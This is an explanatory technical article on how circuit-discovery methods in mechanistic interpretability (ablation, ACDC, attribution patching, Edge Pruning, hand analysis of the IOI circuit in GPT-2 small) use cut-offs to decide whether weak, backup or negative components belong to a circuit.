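# Weak, spread-out contributions in language-model circuits and how the cut-off decides what belongs

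## Circuits, ablation and the problem of weak components

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out a particular task. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained model runs and where in the model each step happens. Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position separately. To identify a circuit, researchers have to decide which of these components belong to it. A few usually have a large effect on the task and clearly belong. Many others help or hinder slightly, and whether they count depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off.

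The best-known example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In every IOI sentence, two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the right answer is the name that occurs only once. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the repeated one and output the other. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

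Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this and identified 26 of its 144 attention heads as involved. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a search algorithm called ACDC on the same model and task. With a strict cut-off, it returned nine heads, all among the 26. With a looser one, it returned a larger circuit that included heads 9.2 and 11.11 (the first number gives the layer, the second the head), which nobody had described before. The procedures differed, and so did the size of effect a head needed to be included.

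### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP. These components pass information through the residual stream, a vector (a long list of numbers) that the model keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word). The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each head and each MLP reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If x is the stream as it enters a layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are that layer's heads, the stream after the heads have acted is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). The model converts the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

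The stream is therefore a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer's input as the original encoding plus the output of every earlier layer. A head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, despite the six layers between them. The paper describes the link between two such layers by "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later layer reads.

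This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph in which any component can feed any later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still starts from this picture. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, together with the input and the output. An edge represents the contribution that one node's output makes to another node's input. The MLP in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 156 incoming edges: one from the input, 144 from heads and 11 from earlier MLPs. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in the whole model when they treat the three inputs of each head separately (the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies). A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges.

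The architecture doesn't set any of the connections to zero, so every edge exists, and a researcher has to find the circuit by measuring how much each one matters.

### Ablation

Researchers usually measure a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with something less informative and running the model on the task. The change in performance is the component's importance score. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one chosen recipient receives. Edge ablation is therefore more specific, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

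Researchers mostly use three kinds of replacement value, and each removes different information.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which deletes everything in it, including whatever stays the same from one prompt to the next. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset. In practice they found the results noisy.
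- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. It removes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives something away. Had they averaged over IOI sentences, the fact that one name is repeated would have survived, because it holds in all of them.
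- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component produces on one other prompt. It removes whatever differs between the two prompts and puts the other prompt's version in its place. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because zeros and averages can push the network into states that no real input would produce.

The ablation method partly determines what the task is. Before GPT-2 small can pick "Mary" over "John", it has to establish that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit found with zero ablation will include the components that do this, whereas mean ablation isolates the choice between the names. A head that only helps to establish that a name comes next could therefore look strong under zero ablation and weak under mean ablation.

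A circuit's performance can be measured by logit difference or KL divergence. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If the right answer, "Mary", has a logit of 15.0 and "John" has 11.5, the difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. KL divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution with the circuit's. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. If there were only two possible tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the circuit gave them 0.5 each, the KL divergence would be 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

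Logit difference and KL divergence can rank weak components differently. A head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference but may well change the KL divergence, since other words lose probability. Heads that work against the right answer are a bigger problem, because removing one increases the logit difference. A search that tries to keep the logit difference high therefore favours removing them, and Conmy and colleagues never recovered such heads in IOI when they optimised for it. Under KL divergence, any departure from the model counts as an error, whether the circuit does the task worse or better.

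### How a hand analysis proceeds

Conmy and colleagues distil the manual method into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric; they decide how finely to divide the model; and they run repeated ablations to remove what the behaviour does not need. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which applies resample ablation only along the direct routes from one head to a chosen target, to find heads that act on the logits without going through other heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most. All three attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them Name Mover Heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect. The researchers then looked for what steers the Name Movers' attention and found four heads that direct it away from the repeated name. They traced the input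 to those four back to heads that detect the repetition. At each stage they pursued the heads whose effect stood out from the rest, which amounts to setting a cut-off by eye.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for checking the result, which most later work has kept in some form. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and F(M) is the average for the intact model. C \ K is C without the set of components K.

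A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference on this test.

A circuit C is complete if it and the full model M still behave alike after ablating the same components in both. For every subset K of C, the gap |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.

Minimality requires that a circuit C contain no unnecessary components. For each component v in C, there should be some set K of other members for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Removing v must therefore change F substantially in at least one condition, though not necessarily when all the other members are working.

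An example from Wang and colleagues shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and either one suffices for the task. C₁ alone is a faithful circuit. But if we remove C₁ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model still succeeds using C₂, so C₁ is incomplete. The union of both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because removing a component of C₁ destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone, even though it has no effect while C₂ is intact.

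Completeness is hard to test in full because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Partly for this reason, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a test that takes less computation. They remove the entire circuit from the model and count it as more complete the more the output degrades. Li and Subramani apply a related test, which they call necessity, and compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size. The definition of faithfulness has changed too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define it as the change in the circuit's score when the input changes from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, divided by the same change in the full model. The ideal value is 1, but the ratio can be higher, for instance when the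 circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

The criteria conflict for a component with a small effect. Leaving it out barely reduces faithfulness. Completeness favours including it because it may matter once other components are removed, while minimality favours excluding it unless its effect is "large" somewhere. The definition sets no threshold for "large".

### What a low score can mean

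A low importance score has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different treatment.

The component may have a small but real effect. In the simplest case, several components each add a little to the same quantity, and ablating one removes only its share. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an ADDER gate, in contrast to an AND gate, which needs every input, and an OR gate, which needs only one. They removed either one or two edges feeding the same component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For edges they had classed as ADDER, removing two did much more harm than removing one, as expected if each contributes independently.

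Removing a component may also have little effect because another makes up for it. For the edges that Chen and colleagues had classed as OR, removing a single one changed little because another still did the job. Wang and colleagues had seen the same thing with whole heads. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name instead. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that one layer compensated for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout.

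Later heads can compensate for an ablated head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the Name Movers, which shows how much of the repair each head accounts for. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, and found that the compensation was usually partial, varied a good deal from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the loss. An ablation score therefore combines a head's own contribution with the response of everything downstream. If a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference and later heads make up 0.7 of the loss, its score is 0.3.

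Finally, the score may be noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat importance as a random variable because each prompt, paired with its corrupted version, gives a component a different score. Researchers want the average over all prompts of the relevant kind, but they have only the average over a sample. Suppose a head's scores average 0.02 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.05, more than twice the average, so researchers cannot tell whether the head helps or hinders. Exact scoring takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or about 66 million runs for GPT-2 small's edges and a thousand prompts, so most automated methods estimate the scores from gradients instead, which adds further error.

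More prompts can separate a small real effect from sampling noise. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error in the example drops to 0.005, so an average of 0.02 would be four standard errors above zero. To detect a substitute, researchers have to intervene on several components together or reverse the experiment, because more prompts won't reveal it. Chen and colleagues reverse the experiment by running one search that corrupts a working model and another that restores parts of a corrupted one. They class an edge as OR if only the restoring search finds it and as ADDER if both searches do. This sorting also depends on a cut-off. If one search returns many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equal in size.

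A cut-off on individual scores treats all these cases alike. Researchers in the field generally expect circuits to be small. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) calls sparsity a prerequisite for meaningful circuit analysis, but reports no evidence that computation in language models is sparse throughout. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) finds that how much of the network is effectively used varies with the input and rises for rarer words. There may not be a single right subgraph, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that ACDC's output depends on the threshold, the metric and the order in which the algorithm visits the edges, and cautions that a recovered circuit may not uniquely identify the mechanism behind it.

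The IOI computation in GPT-2 small seems partly concentrated and partly spread out. A few heads dominate, and the contributions of the others shrink gradually, with no obvious cut-off. A short list of interpreted heads is easy to understand but may omit real contributors. A larger automated circuit includes more of them but may also include substitutes and noise. Ranking all components by score avoids the need for a cut-off but doesn't specify which components make up the circuit. Which description best fits such a computation depends on what the weak components turn out to be.

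## How a cut-off turns graded effects into membership

Effects in a network come in degrees, but an edge or component is either in a circuit or out of it, so every search method needs a rule for turning effects into membership. The rules differ in what the researcher fixes beforehand, which can be the most harm a single deletion may do, the size of the circuit, a penalty for each member, or the performance the circuit has to reach.

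Suppose a model's logit difference on some task is 4.0, the sum of contributions from 23 components. Three of them contribute 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, or 3.0 together. The other twenty contribute 0.05 each and supply the remaining 1.0. There is no noise or compensation, so each component's importance score equals its contribution. A threshold of 0.1 on the scores keeps three components and 75% of the effect. A threshold of 0.04 keeps all 23 components and the whole effect. No threshold keeps only some of the twenty weak components, because they all have the same score.

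### A limit on the harm of each deletion

ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, applies its threshold τ to changes in KL divergence. It works by deletion:

1. The search starts with a subgraph H that contains every edge of the full model G.
2. It moves through the nodes from the output back to the input and, at each node, through the edges that enter it, beginning with those from the latest layers.
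3. For each edge, it applies resample ablation with a corrupted prompt and measures how far the subgraph's predictions now lie from the model's.
4. If D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.

The procedure tests each edge once, against the current subgraph, which has already lost other edges, so the result depends on when the edge is tested. If deleting an edge moves the predictions back towards the full model's, the difference is negative and the procedure always removes the edge, however large its effect.

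The order of deletion matters even among the 23 components, which do not interact. KL divergence rises slowly at first and faster as the predictions move away from the model's. If there were only two possible next tokens, deleting the first weak component would add about 0.00002 to the divergence. Deleting the twentieth, after the other nineteen, would add 0.0014, roughly 60 times as much. Applied to components with τ = 0.0005, ACDC's rule would delete the first nine weak components tested and keep the other eleven, although all twenty do the same thing.

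Within a layer, Conmy and colleagues normally visit the highest-numbered heads first, although the numbering is arbitrary. On the induction task, in which a model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, they got better results by starting with the lowest-numbered heads.

The threshold limits the cost of each deletion, which is a much weaker condition than limiting the total. Let H₀ be the full model and Hₘ the subgraph after m deletions. The divergence starts at zero and each deletion adds less than τ, so

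D(G‖Hₘ) = [D(G‖H₁) − D(G‖H₀)] + … + [D(G‖Hₘ) − D(G‖Hₘ₋₁)] < mτ.

In the IOI run that found heads 9.2 and 11.11, Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.00398 and kept 443 of 32,923 edges. With 32,480 deletions, the bound on the divergence is about 129. Conmy and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.44 for the hand-found IOI circuit. A circuit that ignored the prompt and gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8, so a circuit far worse than blind guessing could still satisfy the bound. To guarantee 0.44 over as many deletions, τ would have to be about 0.0000135, nearly 300 times smaller. A run can end far below the bound, since many deletions may raise the divergence by much less than τ and some may reduce it, but researchers have to measure the finished circuit to find out.

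τ also does not ensure that every edge in the finished circuit is needed. Removing an edge may have an effect larger than τ when ACDC tests it, but a smaller one after later deletions have removed the parts it worked with. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse searches that delete a part whenever the circuit still passes some test of faithfulness. Repeating the passes until no single deletion succeeds gives a circuit they call locally minimal, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of edges, which for GPT-2 small means on the order of a billion tests. A binary search needs about 15 tests but guarantees only that at least one part of the circuit is indispensable.

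### A fixed number of edges

Even one test per edge takes too long in larger models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming code. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate tests by estimating each edge's effect from the slope of the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the task. Let zᵤ be the output of component u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. Let ∇ᵥL be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of component v, measured on the clean prompt. The score of the edge from u to v is then

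(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

or how far the activation would move, multiplied by the slope of the loss in that direction. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The method, edge attribution patching, then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

Choosing k sets the size of the circuit but not its performance. In the additive example, the circuit for k = 3 contains the three strong components. For k = 10, it contains those three and any seven of the twenty weak ones, so there are 77,520 possible circuits, each with 84% of the effect.

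Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with measured effects in a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The method doesn't work when the loss is the KL divergence from the intact model. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so the slope is zero for every edge.

A flat stretch of the loss can also hide a single edge. Suppose performance rises one for one with an activation until it reaches 1 and then stays there, and the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting it lowers performance by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, and so is the score. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this by averaging the slope over m points on the way from the corrupted to the clean prompt. With z and z′ as the embeddings (the input vectors)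 of the two prompts, their score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)).

They use m = 5. If the activation in the example moves in step with the input, the five points lie at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

This version, called integrated gradients, mainly improves the top of the ranking. When Hanna and colleagues compared both kinds of score with measured effects in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients agreed better on roughly the first 50 edges, but the plain version agreed better over the full ranking. Most edges in a circuit of several hundred rank further down, where integrated gradients have no such advantage.

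The k highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit. If a component has no incoming edges in the circuit, all its inputs are corrupted and it contributes nothing, so researchers remove it along with its outgoing edges. They also remove components whose output leads nowhere. Hanna and colleagues reduce these dead ends by growing the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already present. A weak edge can then enter before a stronger one that isn't yet connected. Even so, when they used plain attribution scores for subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), the clean-up removed every edge from their circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

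*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) treats scoring and selection as separate problems. For selection, it uses integer linear programming to find the best set of connected edges of a given size, instead of adding edges one by one. For scoring, it recomputes the scores on resampled prompts and filters out edges whose sign is unstable. This filter removes some weak edges because their scores are unreliable, regardless of the size of their average effect.

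### A price per member

Bhaskar and colleagues object that both ACDC and attribution patching neglect the way edges interact. Their own method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the edges together. Each edge from u to v gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and component v receives

mask × (clean output of u) + (1 − mask) × (corrupted output of u).

Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a term that penalises keeping edges.

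The simplest penalty is a fixed amount λ for each component kept. Suppose a search on the additive example minimises the missing logit difference plus the total penalty. Keeping a component that contributes a reduces the missing difference by a and increases the penalty by λ, so the search keeps the component whenever a is greater than λ. With λ = 0.1, the search keeps three components, and with λ = 0.04 it keeps all 23, as the thresholds did.

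If KL divergence replaces the missing logit difference, and there are again only two possible tokens, a penalty of 0.0005 excludes nine of the weak components and keeps eleven. ACDC produces the same split, but its order of deletion determines which nine are excluded. Here, the masks' starting values and randomness in training determine which of the 167,960 possible sets of nine is excluded.

Researchers have no obvious way to choose λ. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older mask method for comparison with ACDC and ran it with λ values from 0.01 to 250. Bhaskar and colleagues specify a target sparsity t instead. If s is the share of edges removed so far, their penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², and training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep pushing s towards t. Runs usually settle slightly below t, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting t above 1, which no circuit can reach. After training,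 they round each mask to 0 or 1, using a threshold such as 0.5. Their formula for the masks already pushes many values to exactly 0 or 1, so the sparsity target probably affects membership more than the rounding threshold does.

Learning the weights jointly doesn't remove the need for a cut-off. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) mix noise into the model's activations and learn how much of each component's signal must be kept for the output to stay the same. This gives every component a continuous weight. They then set the cut-off so that at most k components pass, and the researcher chooses k.

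### A target for the whole circuit

Another approach is to set a performance target and look for the smallest circuit that meets it. Hanna and colleagues built circuits of increasing size, from 30 edges upwards, and took the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Their scale puts the full model at 100% on clean prompts and 0% on corrupted ones. GPT-2 small's logit difference in their IOI data is 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit needed a logit difference of about 3.23 to reach 85%.

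Unlike τ, a faithfulness target controls the total error, but it doesn't determine which weak components belong to the circuit. In the additive example, a 90% target requires a logit difference of 3.6. The three strong components supply 3.0, and the smallest circuit gets the other 0.6 from any twelve of the twenty weak ones. There are 125,970 ways to choose those twelve, all giving circuits of the same size and faithfulness. Two of these circuits may share only four of their twelve weak components. Each of the eight weak components that a circuit leaves out contributes as much to the model's logit difference as each of the twelve it includes.

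*LAWFUL* (2026) describes a search that adds whichever component helps most until the circuit reaches 30% of the model's performance, then 40%, and so on up to 90%. At each stage, it tries removing the newly added components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. This can reduce the effect of an unlucky order of deletion, but it wouldn't help in the additive example, where every order leaves the same number of components. The search breaks ties in a fixed order, so the numbering of the components would determine which twelve are included.

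Researchers can also choose the cut-off after comparing the circuits that different values produce. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuit size and KL divergence at a range of ACDC thresholds, discards any threshold if another gives a circuit that is both smaller and closer to the model, and selects one of the rest. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the number of edges by a factor of two to three, but changed performance on other groups of inputs by at most 5.5 percentage points, so circuits of quite different sizes performed similarly.

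### When either of two paths is enough

The individual scores describe the components correctly in the additive example, but not when one path can replace another. Suppose two parallel paths are joined by OR, so either one alone produces the full logit difference of 2.0. Each path then has an importance score of zero, but ablating both removes the full difference.

When either of two paths is enough on its own, a threshold on exact individual scores drops both, and the circuit fails. ACDC deletes whichever path it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the second, because the circuit now needs it. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an MLP that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if x, y or both are 1. ACDC found one of the two heads. A gradient-based ranking found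 neither, because when both inputs are 1, a small change to either leaves the output the same.

Integrated gradients would do better in this case. If x and y fall from 1 to 0 together, two of the five points lie where the output still depends on the inputs, and each head gets a score of 0.4. But this only works because the method moves both inputs at once.

Chen and colleagues note that learned masks usually recover one input of an OR gate, as ACDC does, and that the masks' starting values influence which one. They also derive what the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit must contain. A faithful circuit needs every edge that feeds an AND gate or adds to a sum, but only one edge from each OR gate. A complete circuit, meaning one whose removal destroys the behaviour, needs every OR edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each AND gate. A search that rewards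 faithfulness and small size therefore favours omitting backup paths, even if its measurements are perfect.

### Components that push against the answer

A model might have three components that contribute 3.0, 1.0 and −1.0 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.0. A search that maximises the logit difference leaves out the negative component, and the resulting circuit scores 4.0, or 133% of the model's total. A search for the smallest circuit that matches the model can drop both the 1.0 and the −1.0 components, because they cancel out. The remaining component has a faithfulness of exactly 100%, although the circuit omits two of the three components that affect the output.

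ACDC with KL divergence can also delete both components. If τ is high enough for ACDC to delete the positive component first, deleting the negative one then restores the model's original predictions, so ACDC deletes it too. With a lower τ, ACDC keeps both.

Hadad and colleagues use a toy Boolean circuit to show that testing parts individually can also make a circuit too large. Three parts of the toy circuit compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them by XOR (exclusive or), so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing any one of these parts gives the wrong output, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output correct, so the part that computes x₂ is enough. Each copy of x₁ passes the test for necessity only because the other is present. The components worth 1.0 and −1.0 behave the same way if the circuit has to match the model's 3.0 closely.

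The usual way to keep negative components is to rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. Hanna and colleagues do this deliberately, pointing out that ranking by signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but lacks components with a significant negative effect on the task. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* finds, however, that absolute ranking may include too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. In the benchmark it addresses, signed scores suit a measure that rewards performance, while absolute scores suit one that penalises departures from the model in either direction.

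Conmy and colleagues tried changing ACDC's rule instead, so that it would keep the subgraph's logit difference close to the model's. This was unstable, and in one run the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When it was above the model's, the rule favoured deleting helpful components that it would have kept when it was below. Whether a component survived therefore depended on whether the subgraph's logit difference was above or below the model's when the search reached that component.

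### Doing without a line

Under all these rules, the researcher decides how large an effect has to be, either directly or through a size, a penalty or a target. A statistical test replaces that judgement with a comparison against chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applies such tests to connections between components and limits the expected share of false positives. Its scores measure how closely the directions one component writes to match those another reads from. The scores come from the weights alone, so they show which connections are possible, and a pair can score high without affecting a given task. Across several models, 70–89% of head pairs differed clearly from chance, some more closely matched than expected and others less. With so many pairs passing, such a test separates real structure from chance but wouldn't produce a small circuit.

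Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives up the line altogether. Sun contrasts the usual "hard" circuit, which assigns 0 or 1 to every edge and can change with the metric and the threshold, with a "soft" circuit, which assigns a real number:

c(e) = average over the task of [L(model without edge e) − L(model)].

A soft circuit is the complete list of importance scores for a model's edges. Sun computed one for each of 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 edges. The kinds differed in how many digits each of the two numbers had. Sun compared the circuits by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the edges in the same order.

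Grouping the circuits still required a cut-off. Sun counts two circuits as equivalent when their correlation reaches a value α. At α = 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem fell into one group. At 0.6 there were roughly five groups, and close to 1 each kind formed its own group. To see which edges the circuits shared, Sun also converted them back into hard circuits by keeping the top 200 components. The correlation between circuits is a rank correlation, so the order of the many thousands of weak edges has far more combined weight than the order of the few strong ones.

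A soft circuit is an ideal description of the additive example. It lists 23 scores that add up to the full 4.0, and nobody has to choose among 125,970 equivalent circuits. But its scores still come from ablating one edge at a time, so the two paths joined by OR both score zero, the same as edges that do nothing, although together they account for a logit difference of 2.0.

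## What hand-found circuits record about their own weak members

Researchers who find a circuit by hand also have to decide where to stop, and they rarely state a rule. They follow the effects that stand out, test the result and report how much of the behaviour it reproduces. Their papers often describe weaker parts that the final diagram hides or omits, sometimes only in an appendix. Three analyses give enough detail to show where the researchers stopped and why. They cover IOI, a task about comparing years and a task about documenting a Python function.

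### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sort their 26 heads into seven classes. Two Negative Name Mover Heads oppose the three Name Mover Heads, and four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) steer the Name Movers' attention. Two Previous Token Heads, four Induction Heads and three Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition. The last eight are Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when the regular Name Movers are missing. The circuit's faithfulness of 87% corresponds to a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56.

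The circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads. Each head acts at a particular position in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues also count head-position pairs. The circuit contains 1.1% of those.

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 looked weak from the start. The researchers found them while tracing what helps the S-Inhibition Heads find the repeated name, and called them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread over several words. Head 5.8 gives less than a tenth of its attention to the word an Induction Head should attend to. Head 0.10 did not stand out on sequences of random tokens, where the other two Duplicate Token Heads clearly attended to repeats. The researchers kept all three fuzzy heads because they hypothesized that these heads amplify a signal that stronger heads also send.

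### How the Backup Name Movers got in

Wang and colleagues were surprised that removing all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated their search with those heads removed. Heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers opposed the right answer less, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

The researchers excluded the heads that now helped but already belonged to another class, and kept the eight others whose effect was above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Other heads could presumably have replaced some of the eight.

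The heads in this class also differ more than you would expect from its name. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly attends to the repeated name and copies it, while 9.7 attends to that name's second appearance and writes against it. The eight are alike in the size of their effect after one particular intervention, and Wang and colleagues did not study their differences further.

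### Passing minimality at 1%

To test minimality, the researchers looked for a separate set of other heads for each head, whose removal would expose that head's effect. All 26 heads passed, meaning that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. The results for seven of them show how much the heads differ.

| Head | Class | Removed beforehand | Logit difference with the head | Without it | Change as a share of 3.56 |
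|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5.8 | Induction (fuzzy) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | the three Name Movers | 2.11 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | the other name-moving heads and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

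Head 9.0, like 11.9, passes only in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability to do the task. Its effect of 0.04 is 1% of the full model's logit difference but 9% of the logit difference that remained in that circuit, so whether it counts as negligible depends on which of the two it is compared with.

Head 9.6 is one of the three with the largest direct effect on the right answer, yet the table shows that removing it after the other two Name Movers improves performance, probably because other heads overcompensate. The minimality test measures only the size of a change, not its direction, so 9.6 still passes, with a slightly lower score than the backup head 10.10. The table also lists the intact circuit at 2.62, the starting value for 9.9, although a faithfulness of 87% implies about 3.10. Small differences in the table therefore deserve some caution.

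Wang and colleagues removed six of the backup heads one after another. Each removal lowered the logit difference by between 0.12 and 0.42, and together they lowered it from 2.11 to 0.81. The total drop of 1.30 is as large as the effect of head 0.1, the highest-scoring head in the table. But the Name Movers had already been removed, so this drop is little evidence of what the backups contribute in the intact model.

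The 1% figure describes the heads in the circuit, but it was not the criterion for including them. The minimality test did not cover the 118 heads outside the circuit, some of which might also have reached 1% under favourable conditions.

Whether a component passes can also depend on how finely researchers divide the model. Niels and Iván, who examined the three criteria in a 2023–24 research training programme, point out that two components that always cancel each other out both pass when researchers test them separately but fail when researchers test them as a single unit.

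### The completeness tests and the smaller circuit

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose the heads to remove from both the circuit and the model in three ways:

- They drew ten sets of circuit members at random. The circuit and the model stayed close.
- They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the Name Movers. Again the two stayed close.
- They built sets step by step, each time drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding whichever made the most difference. After some of these removals, the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart.

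The gap of 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference, which matches the 87% faithfulness figure only by coincidence. The MLPs ran normally on both sides of the comparison, so the gap must come from attention outside the circuit, meaning the other 118 heads or the circuit's own heads at positions the researchers had not assigned to them. In the intact model, all of this attention together adds only 0.46 to the logit difference.

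The sets behind the large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Three of the four sets they list contain 5.8, the fuzzy head with an effect of 7% in the minimality test. They built the sets partly by random draws, so this may be partly luck, but it suggests that a weak member can matter a great deal in combination.

The researchers also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half of the full circuit, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy ones. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, which they call comparable to the full circuit's. If the score is the gap in logit difference, as they define it, the naive circuit is closer to the model than the full circuit, whose gap is 0.46. One reason may be that the omissions offset each other, since the naive circuit lacks both heads that help and heads that hinder.

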